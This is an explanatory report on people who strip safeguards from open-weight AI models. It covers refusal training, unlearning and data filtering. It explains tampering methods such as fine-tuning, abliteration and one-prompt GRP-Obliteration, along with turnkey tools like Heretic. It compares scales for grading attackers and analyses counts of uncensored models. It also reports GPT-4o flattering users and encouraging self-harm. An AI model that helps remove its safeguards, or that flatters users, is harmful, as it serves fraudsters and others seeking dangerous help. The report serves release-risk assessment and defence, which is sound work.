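# Who removes safeguards from open-weight AI models: attacker skill, tools and populations

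## Open weights, safeguards and the people who change them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. These parameters, called weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training and then uses to turn an input into an output. They are stored in files, which can be small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop's drive. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has about 117 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The developer usually doesn't release the training data and training code, which is why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones.

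Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and an open release lets people without that money study the model, adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, or run it on their own machines to keep records private. Much of this depends on the freedom to change the model, including its safeguards, which are the measures meant to stop it from helping with harm. Someone who wants a model that answers every request can alter one that declines some. Altering a released model in a way that weakens its safeguards is called tampering.

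### What a developer gives up

A company that offers a model only through its own website or programming interface can add protections that are separate from the weights. It can filter inputs and outputs, verify customers, look for misuse and close accounts. A developer can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Nobody can monitor how people use the model on their own computers.

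*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much of the protection sits outside a model's weights. In this test from the summer of 2026, the British and American state institutes for AI testing compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with closed American models. They disabled the safeguards surrounding the American models, which are on in the versions sold to the public, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. Kimi K3, whose weights were due for release within days, attempted to develop exploits and carry out offensive operations, and its safeguards did not prevent it, so an attacker had little to remove for that kind of request.

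The developer also loses the ability to undo a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot roll back and which people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models (a "model hub"). At release, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals and that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

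Hubs can still delete a model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer who publishes weights therefore needs safeguards that will withstand tampering methods not yet invented, because nobody can patch every copy.

### Refusing and not knowing

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the only developer safeguards that remain are those built into the weights. Most of these come from refusal training, in which the developer takes a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further to decline harmful requests. This training does not remove the knowledge the model would need to answer those requests.

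Developers can instead try to remove harmful knowledge from a model after training, using methods called unlearning, but the results so far are shallow. Sondej (2026), in *RepSelect*, notes that fine-tuning, or just a handful of examples in the prompt, brings the suppressed behaviour back, and attributes this to methods that edit internal representations the model also needs for harmless material. Researchers who design such defences often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack them, even the best defences fail within several hundred steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

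A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text about biology relevant to weapons. A list of keywords picked out suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then selected which of them to drop from the last stage of training. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computation used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

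This result has three limits. First, the 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, so many attackers could train for longer, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether finding suitable training text would slow them down. Second, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a defence added after training helped with this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage. They add that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model's help may add little. Third, filtering suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favourable for removing a whole scientific or technical domain and unfavourable for preventing general tendencies such as toxicity. Whether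 filtering works for skills used in both attack and defence is still an open question.

Hacking is the obvious example of such a skill. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to preserve its general coding ability. The model scored 81.0 per cent on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the measures, according to company figures in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It kept much of its hacking ability and still outperformed its predecessor. *DETER* (2026) reports that going further, by actively suppressing a subject while the model is first learning, makes that subject substantially harder to teach back than either filtering alone or unlearning afterwards.

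A single model can have both sorts of safeguard. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and later trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing the refusals gives an attacker access to abilities the model already has, but to add knowledge the model never learned, the attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

### Ways of changing a model

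*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Most of it is innocent, such as a law firm adapting a model to its documents. To remove safeguards, a person trains the model on harmful material, or on ordinary conversations with every refusal deleted. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found both approaches in use. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Another method leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones, called a low-rank adapter, which needs much less computing power and storage. Some people presumably weaken safeguards without knowing it, because even harmless fine-tuning can do so. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on harmless encyclopedia text, one of the stronger defences added after training quickly stopped working, while filtering kept working.

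*Abliteration* edits the weights without retraining. It is based on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A model's internal activity at each point in a text is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each of 13 open chat models, harmful requests shifted this activity along one particular direction. The models largely stopped refusing when the researchers erased that direction, and refused even harmless requests when they added it. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga can be dangerous. A permanent change to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction, does little damage to the model's other abilities, and requires no examples of harmful answers.

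On a standard set of harmful requests, the method worked about 79 per cent of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Meta's Llama 2 was released in 2023, the year before the method appeared. Against a Llama 2 model of the same size, the method worked 23 per cent of the time when the developer's default instructions preceded the conversation and 80 per cent without them. Anyone running the model at home can leave those instructions out.

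Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that each has a distinct direction, that these directions share a common core, and that some components of refusal remain after one direction is removed. *Minionese* (2026) reviews this research and includes evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. These findings don't restore much confidence in refusal training, but they do suggest why a crude edit can leave some refusals in place.

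*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into a single model, without the data preparation that fine-tuning requires. People merge models to combine their strengths. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of modified models and the applications built on them, describes how makers merge an uncensored model (one published with its refusals deliberately reduced) with others that reason better.

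*Quantization* stores each weight at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory and runs faster but usually loses a little accuracy. OpenAI stores most of the weights of gpt-oss at a little over four bits each, so the smaller of the two models can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Casper and colleagues list both merging and quantization among the changes that can weaken a model's safety, but people mostly quantize for convenience. Quantization matters here because it lets people run a model somebody else has tampered with on an ordinary laptop instead of a specialist's server.

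All four produce a derivative of the original model. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and uses a prompt, perhaps a role-play or a request in code, to get it to answer what it would normally refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes the two on the grounds that a jailbreak takes skill to write and a provider may block it, whereas a change to the weights is permanent and carries over to every copy. Arditi and colleagues use the term differently, calling their own edit of the weights a "white-box jailbreak" although the prompt stays the same.

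### Producers, redistributors and end users

Copies of a modified model keep the changes to its weights, so people can benefit from those changes without ever meeting the person who made them. 10a Labs distinguish producers, who remove the safety behaviour, from redistributors, who only convert the modified models into formats that run on consumer hardware. End users then run the converted models.

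One chain in the survey starts with Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version from a well-known maker of such models, who used fine-tuning and a form of abliteration. This version reportedly refuses 2.2 per cent of the time. Redistributors then published 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 77 projects that use either this model or Venice.ai's paid service, including chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. The programmers behind these projects did not need to know how to remove refusals, and their users need to know even less. In the wider survey, 110 projects mention a link to the messaging service Telegram, where users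 can message an uncensored model as they would any other contact.

The number of people who can use a tampered model can be far larger than the number who can tamper with one. Suppose that one in ten thousand of the people who download a model can remove its refusals. The safeguard stops the other 9,999 only as long as that person keeps the result private. Once that person publishes it, the others need only find the file and run it, or find someone who runs it for them. Many tampered models are already available, and turnkey tools, which let users remove refusals without understanding the steps, increase the number of people who can produce more.

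The first question still matters, because a safeguard has some value even if the most skilled hobbyist can break it. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and some of them will not look for a derivative either. Even those who would use one have to wait until a good derivative appears. Publication also helps an attacker only if somebody has published the right thing. Refusals are much the same obstacle for everyone, so a single derivative without them serves the novelist, the fraudster and the merely curious. But a person who wants a particular piece of knowledge that a developer filtered out has to restore it alone, unless some producer wanted the same thing, had the material and was willing to share the result. For that person, and for a group that tampers in private and never publishes, the first question is the one that counts.

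A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs both answers for each safeguard. For refusals, what matters is the skill of the most capable person likely to publish a modified version, who may have no harmful purpose. For filtered knowledge, the relevant skill is closer to that of the attacker who wants the knowledge.

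## Grading attackers by skill and resources

A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may do nothing against a well-funded laboratory, so a claim that a safeguard works is incomplete until the developer names an attacker. Security specialists sort attackers into tiers by skill, money, time, organisation and equipment. A safeguard's design tier is the most capable tier that the developer built it to stop. A design tier is only useful if the people who set it and the people who judge it use the same scale, and several scales exist. Two come from computer security, where the attacker tries to break into somebody else's system. A third, from 2026, is specifically about releasing open-weight models.

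### RAND's five levels

RAND, an American research organisation, set out its scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies can stop outsiders from stealing the weights of their closed models. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the levels unchanged and applies them to the theft of research know-how. The figures below are upper limits, and "OC" stands for operational capacity.

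| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the organisation |
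| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND grades each operation rather than the group behind it. A skilled criminal group's attacks count as OC2 or even OC1 when it attacks targets indiscriminately, but as OC3 when it spends months on one company. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Whether a defence would withstand a state therefore depends on how badly the state wants what the defence protects.

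The scale combines funding, expertise, headcount, infrastructure and existing access into one number, and each level by definition includes everything the levels below it can do. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification and advises readers to adjust where an attacker doesn't fit. Experts rated how feasible 38 methods of theft are at each level, from 1 to 5, and RAND used the ratings to decide which defences a company needs. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

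### The STIX vocabulary

Security teams exchange information about attacks in a standard format called STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression. OASIS (2025), the non-profit standards body that publishes it, defines seven levels of sophistication:

1. *None*: a person with average computer skills who runs tools without understanding them and cannot launch a targeted attack.
2. *Minimal*: someone who uses well-known scripts against known weaknesses, often called a script-kiddie.
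3. *Intermediate*: someone with the skills of an IT professional, who uses attack toolkits proficiently, plans the attack and can make small changes to the tools.
4. *Advanced*: someone who writes tools but relies on other people to find the weaknesses.
5. *Expert*: someone who also finds and attacks weaknesses that nobody knew about.
6. *Innovator*: typically a well-funded team that discovers new weaknesses and develops new techniques against virtually any technology.
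7. *Strategic*: state actors who can plant weaknesses in commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery.

Resources go in a different field, with six values: individual, club, contest, team, organization and government. (A contest is a short-lived, perhaps anonymous effort towards a single goal.) OASIS separates resources from sophistication because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while a near-beginner may have the backing of an organised crime ring. Neither fits naturally on RAND's single scale. The separation is incomplete, because the definitions of the top two levels of sophistication mention funding, teams and governments. An exceptionally skilled person working alone without money would therefore be hard to place above "expert".

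STIX also has fields for motive and role. The motives include personal satisfaction, notoriety, profit and ideology. The roles include the author of a malicious program, the person who provides the infrastructure for an attack and the person who carries it out. These roles are close to the division between producers, redistributors and end users of modified models, although OASIS had ordinary hacking in mind.

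### Zhang's six attributes

STIX works best when investigators already know something about an attacker, but a developer about to publish weights has to consider people who haven't done anything yet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes a scale for assessing them. It covers attackers who might use a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and scores each attacker separately on six attributes, which have 29 tiers in total.

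| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls their own copy | Builds tools and automated workflows around a model | Changes the weights directly | Goes beyond what the field thought possible |
| P: prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots work independently | Has intuitive mastery, innovates |
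| C: organisational capacity | One person, or a cluster of two to four | About 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| I: operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Self-controlled, purpose-built | Large-scale, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| F: financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
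| T: time horizon | Under 24 hours | One day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

"Technical sophistication" refers to skill with AI models, and "prior domain knowledge" to what the person already knows about the harmful subject, such as virology or breaking into networks. Infrastructure covers what an attacker already has, and financial capacity covers what they could still buy. Five of the attributes have five tiers and one has four, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. Nobody would use more than a few of these, but scoring each attribute separately lets two people who disagree about an attacker see which score they disagree about.

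The evidence is stronger for some cut-offs than for others. The cut-offs for money are based on what attackers have spent. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices, which puts them in the third tier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million making it. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are few cases.

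The time tiers rest on weaker evidence. They draw on how long terrorists in the United States spent planning, using the 272 of 1,360 cases with usable dates, and on how long intruders stayed in computer networks before being noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation and treats the figures as rough proxies. The organisation tiers come mainly from a study of 254 cases of terrorist groups. None of these datasets covers people who tamper with models, so the tier boundaries may not separate them usefully.

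Scoring attackers is harder than the table suggests. In one of Zhang's two worked examples, a radicalised microbiology graduate who acts alone and has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots gets S2. But S2 is for people who run their own models, and the description fits S1. In the other, a criminal group of five that rents its infrastructure gets I3, although tier 3 is for attackers who own and operate what they use, and commercially available computing belongs in tier 1. Zhang checks the taxonomy against 13 criteria for a sound classification, but none involves asking independent raters to score the same attacker. Without such a test, a developer who publishes a profile would do well to include the reason for each score.

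### The attackers in developers' policies

Many AI companies have published safety policies that describe how they will respond if a model becomes dangerous. Zhang collected the policies of twelve developers as of April 2026 and extracted every description of a person or group who might misuse a model for hacking or for the kinds of weapons described above. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no such attacker. Anthropic describes several attackers for weapons but none for hacking.

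Companies that describe attackers label their skill levels inconsistently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft gives someone with a science education as an example of a "medium-skilled" actor. Amazon calls someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking "moderately skilled". OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could well include all three. If two of these companies each said that a model gives no serious help to medium-skilled attackers, a reader could not tell whether they meant the same thing.

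Magic, a developer of coding models, describes its attacker most specifically, as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. An evaluator could build a test around this description, and a critic could object that few undergraduates have $1 million. The term "well-resourced", which several companies use without giving a figure, is much harder to dispute. Zhang adds that some of the same companies promise realistic evaluations, though an evaluation can only be realistic with respect to a particular attacker.

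Most of the descriptions cover how much a person knows about biology or hacking and what they can spend, but seldom mention whether the person can change a model. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, is an exception because it lists fine-tuning among the techniques it considers. This omission matters less for a closed model, because outsiders can't get the weights unless somebody steals or leaks them. Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing the model at the level of RAND's OC3. That argument is sensible for a closed model but fails once a developer publishes the weights, because attackers no longer need to steal them.

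Zhang notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, are largely absent from this kind of public disclosure. Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral are not among the twelve either. OpenAI and Meta, which have both released weights, do describe attackers. A company may keep a detailed account of its attackers private, but a hospital or government that wants to know which attackers a DeepSeek model should withstand has little public information to use.

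### Applying the scales to published weights

RAND's levels measure how well a group can break in. The methods that the experts rated include bribery, wiretaps, stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws, none of which is needed to obtain an open-weight model. RAND excludes such models from its study, reasoning that there is no value in securing particular copies of a public model. It also says little about what happens after a theft, because it considers running a stolen model easy. A thief needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The levels therefore don't grade what attackers can do with a model they already have, which is the open-weight developer's concern.

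The figures for headcount, time and money are still useful, since tampering also takes people, hours and computing. But the levels grade expertise in hacking, whereas tampering takes expertise in machine learning, and a machine learning graduate student or an experienced network intruder may have only one of the two. This undermines the assumption that each level includes the abilities of those below it. A criminal syndicate at OC3 can do everything an amateur hacker at OC1 can do, but there is no reason to expect it to be better at editing weights than an enthusiast who specializes in it.

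Successes also add up differently in safeguard removal than in theft, because one success is enough if the producer publishes the result, which a thief has good reasons not to do. RAND's ratings are for a single operation, and it cautions that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than any one of them. Suppose each attempt to remove a safeguard has a one per cent chance of working and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because people copy each other's methods, so the number is only an illustration.

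Zhang's taxonomy avoids the break-in problem because none of its six attributes requires a break-in. Its skill scale puts running a model on one's own computer at tier 2 of 5. Changing weights directly, which includes fine-tuning and abliteration, is tier 4, and Zhang labels the people who can do it experts. That ranking is reasonable if a person has to write the code, but it is doubtful now that some tools remove refusals with a single command, because a person who can install a model can probably also run the tool.

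That person is hard to score on Zhang's tiers, which reflect the most advanced way in which someone can work with a model. On that reading, anyone with a turnkey tool is at S4, alongside people who design new training methods, and the word "expert" no longer means much. If the score reflects understanding instead, the same person is at S2, but then S4 no longer marks the skill needed to remove refusals. This is less of a problem in STIX because its lowest level is for people who run tools they don't understand. Zhang based the skill tiers on STIX but left that level out.

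One possible fix is to give each attacker two scores, one for what they can do unaided and one for what they can do with tools and files that others have published. Someone who writes an abliteration program would score S4 on both. Someone who runs the program would score S2 unaided and S4 with help. Someone who downloads a derivative is at S2 and gets the same model without changing any weights. The gap between the two scores would measure how much of an attacker's ability depends on other people's work, and so how much they would lose if hubs removed that work.

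The money tiers have a similar weakness. Zhang places buying a dedicated computing cluster for fine-tuning in the third tier, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the fourth, at $1 million to $10 million. Some tampering is far cheaper, such as the 17-hour attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, which needed only two data-centre processors. Zhang prices each processor at about $40,000, so buying two would put an attacker in the third tier. Renting them for 17 hours would cost a small fraction of that, and rented computing counts as a publicly available resource, the lowest tier of infrastructure. A developer who assumes that attackers buy their equipment will therefore overestimate the cost of an attack this size.

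### Three attackers scored

The following three attackers are invented, with details chosen to make scoring possible.

The hobbyist works alone and wants a model that doesn't refuse requests. Over three weeks of evenings, the hobbyist writes code to edit the weights, spends $400 on rented processors and publishes the edited model on a model hub. The hobbyist has no special knowledge of weapons or hacking.

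The fraud group has eight members and an informal leader. It sends fake investment offers in campaigns that last about three months and cost $30,000 each. One member can run a downloaded model on a rented server, but nobody can modify one. The group has access to bank accounts in other people's names.

The state unit has 60 staff under a central command, a $5 million budget, and its own servers and hacking tools. It pursues the same targets for years. Most of the staff are outstanding hackers, and a few are engineers who can fine-tune models.

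| | Hobbyist | Fraud group | State unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S4 | S2 | S4 |
| Prior domain knowledge | P1 | P4, if fraud counts as a domain | P5 |
| Organisational capacity | C1 | C2 | C4 |
| Operational infrastructure | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Financial capacity | F1 | F2 | F4 |
| Time horizon | T3, if the project counts | T4 | T5 |
| Average score | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Single label | Low | Medium | High |

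Two of the scores depend on assumptions. Fraud is not among the harms Zhang covers, and the group would get P1 or P2 for knowledge of hacking. Zhang also defines time horizon as the period over which someone pursues a harmful objective. The hobbyist has no such objective, so strictly that box should be empty. Averaging the scores is also questionable, since the step from F1 to F2 isn't the same size as the step from C1 to C2, but anyone who reduces a profile to one word presumably does something similar.

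RAND's levels are no better for grading these three attackers. The state unit fits well within OC4. The fraud group has more people, time and money than OC2 allows, which points to OC3, but OC3 describes experienced security professionals and the group's members can't hack. The hobbyist can't break into anything and arguably belongs below OC1.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with fraud and sets the design tier at "medium". The refusals withstand everything the fraud group can do to the weights, so the safeguard meets its specification. But the hobbyist, who is labelled "low", removes the refusals in three weeks and publishes the model, and the fraud group downloads it. The overall label doesn't show that the hobbyist, though the weakest attacker overall, matches the state unit in the technical skill needed to remove refusals. If the developer had looked only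 at the technical scores, the hobbyist would have been the obvious attacker to plan for.

The ranking changes again if the developer has filtered hacking knowledge out of the training data, because an attacker then needs suitable material as well as skill. The hobbyist has the skill but would struggle to tell good material from bad. The state unit has both, but it may also have the least to gain because it already employs so many outstanding hackers. The fraud group doesn't need the knowledge for what it does now. The attacker to worry about would know enough about hacking to choose the material and have the technical ability to use it, but would lack the expertise to manage without the model. None of the three fits that description, and a rating of "low", "medium" or "high" would not help a developer identify an attacker who does. Zhang makes a related point about the microbiology graduate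 and the criminal group, who are about equally capable overall but call for different tests.

Even together, the six scores don't show whether an attacker shares the modified model, which an open-weight developer needs to know. Two hobbyists can have identical profiles even if one keeps the model on a home computer and the other uploads it. The STIX fields for role and motive would help distinguish them, because someone who wants notoriety has a reason to publish the model, while someone who only wants a more obliging chatbot may not bother.

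## How much skill it takes to remove a safeguard

Removing a model's refusals used to take five kinds of expertise. Someone had to prepare training examples, write or adapt the training code, find hardware with enough memory and get the model running on it, and check that the model had stopped refusing and still worked. Methods that edit the weights directly required knowing which parts of the model to change. Since 2023, software has automated much of this work, some parts more fully than others.

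### Cheap before it was easy

Researchers showed early on that removing safeguards costs little. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). They trained a low-rank adapter on a single graphics card, and the model then refused roughly one per cent of the time, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI. The same year Yang and colleagues used a technique they called "shadow alignment" to remove safeguards with about 100 examples and an hour of computing. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples and a few dollars to remove the safeguards from a commercial model whose owner let customers fine-tune it.

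These prices leave out the labour of the researchers, who knew how to choose examples, pick training settings and measure refusals. Someone with $200 and no background in machine learning could not have got the same result. On Zhang's scale, the attack on Llama 2 is in the lowest tier for money needed and the second-highest for technical skill.

The need for examples has since almost disappeared. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a method called GRP-Obliteration that starts from one prompt, without a sample answer. The Peak's *One simple trick for breaking down AI guardrails* mentions a Microsoft study, evidently the same work, that broke the safeguards of 15 models "with a single prompt". The method is a form of training rather than a jailbreak. Software has the model write several answers to the prompt and rewards the ones that score best. This saves the work of collecting data, but an attacker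 still has to set up the scoring and the training, so it isn't obviously easier for a beginner.

General fine-tuning toolkits supply the training code, and some researchers have also packaged safeguard removal itself. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combined fine-tuning, abliteration and a set of tests in one program, so that developers could find out what their models would do without safeguards. The program includes 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and automatically searches for good training settings. Users would otherwise need skill to choose these settings, because small differences in them can determine whether a supposedly tamper-resistant safeguard fails. Users still needed some knowledge of a model's internals to abliterate a model from an unfamiliar family, because they had to specify which components the software should edit.

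Hosted training services supply and manage the hardware. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes packaged instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own). They let the agent choose a processor suited to the model's size, decide between full fine-tuning and an adapter, submit the job to rented machines, monitor it and publish the finished model. Anthropic's listing for the plugin, *Hugging Face Skills*, shows 34,575 installs. That figure counts installs rather than training runs, and most of these users presumably have no interest in removing refusals.

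A company that hosts training can inspect the jobs it runs, though it is unclear how much protection this gives. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its owner's fine-tuning service.

### Heretic

Abliteration was well suited to full automation because it requires no training and no harmful answers. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals required a working knowledge of the internals of a transformer, the design behind most language models, until November 2025. Then Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that removes refusals with a single command. It automatically searches for the edit that removes the most refusals with the least damage to the model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against abliteration, describes automated removal without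 training as the dominant form of tampering with open-weight models.

In May 2026 the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its article, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The modified model answered questions that the original had refused. This is about the closest thing to a public test of what a non-specialist can do, but it is not a rigorous one. The newspaper ran its tests with Alice, an AI security company, and did not say how much help the reporters had. It also gave no refusal rate and did not assess whether the answers were correct.

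Alice (2026) says that abliteration no longer requires labelled data, a cluster of processors or more than minimal expertise. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, says that a task that once needed a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory is now within reach of anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop. Alice sells safety testing, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The Financial Times reported no such interest for Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, who made a milder claim. He said that removing safeguards once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for an average one.

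Weidmann told the Financial Times that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He wrote the program he used, so the figure is better evidence of how quickly a modified version can appear than of how little skill removing safeguards takes.

### How much of the surge Heretic caused

If removal became easier when Heretic was released in November 2025, more people should have started doing it then. 10a Labs counted uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Excluding repackaged copies, producers published about 89 new models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

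The timing fits this explanation, since none of the survey's models from October 2025 were made with Heretic, while 132 were in November, or 55.5 per cent of that month's output. The share was 54 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, but this still leaves nearly half of a much larger total that was made without Heretic. The following table splits the monthly output, assuming that the 54 per cent share held for the whole period and that the 640 producers are all those who had published before Heretic.

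| Monthly average | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All new originals | 89 | 338 |
| Made with Heretic | 0 | about 183 |
| Made by other or unidentified means | 89 | about 155 |
| Producers publishing for the first time | about 29 | about 92 |

The output of models made without Heretic therefore rose by about 75 per cent, and Heretic can hardly have caused that rise directly. On this simple comparison, Heretic accounts for at most 183 of the 249 additional models a month, or a little under three quarters.

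Even that may overstate Heretic's effect. Some people who used Heretic would otherwise have published models made with an older method. The average of 89 models a month also hides any growth during those 22 months, and some growth is likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose output had risen steadily from 30 models a month at the start of 2024 to 148 in October 2025, which also averages 89. If that trend had continued, producers would have published about 163 a month over the following period without any new tool. Heretic would then have roughly doubled output, rather than nearly quadrupled it.

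There are two good reasons to expect it. First, producers had more models to work on. Models of Chinese origin rose from one per cent of new uncensored production in early 2024 to 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. Each new family gives producers another set of refusals to remove. Second, interest was growing. In mid-2024 programmers on GitHub created about 30 applications a month that used uncensored models, and by late 2025 they created between 140 and 188 a month. 10a Labs date the acceleration to the middle of 2025, before Heretic, and link it to software that made uncensored models easier to run.

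The error could also be in the other direction, since some of the 155 models in the table may well be unlabelled products of Heretic. 10a Labs could not identify the technique behind 21 per cent of the originals, and recognised another 17 per cent as abliteration but could not name the tool.

New base models and wider interest explain a gradual rise better than they explain a jump in one month, when more than half of the output suddenly came from one program, Heretic. So Heretic very probably increased production, though these figures don't show by how much. The causes also reinforce each other, because people can make more derivatives of a new model family when each takes only minutes. One Heretic user covered 72 families of base models in 79 days.

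It is unclear whether the new producers are less skilled. Only 48.7 per cent of Heretic's users published just one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used fine-tuning methods. Heretic's users averaged 4.6 models each, even though they had only a few months in which to publish again, while people who removed refusals by fine-tuning on data without them averaged 2.1. 10a Labs conclude that Heretic enlarged the pool of repeat producers. An influx of curious beginners would probably have left many people with one model each, so the figures fit at least as well with enthusiasts who already understood models and could now make each one faster. Records of whether Heretic's users had published models before, and of what kind, would be better evidence.

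### Coding agents

Heretic performs one task on the models it supports, but a coding agent can in principle write whatever program the task requires, including for a model that no existing tool supports.

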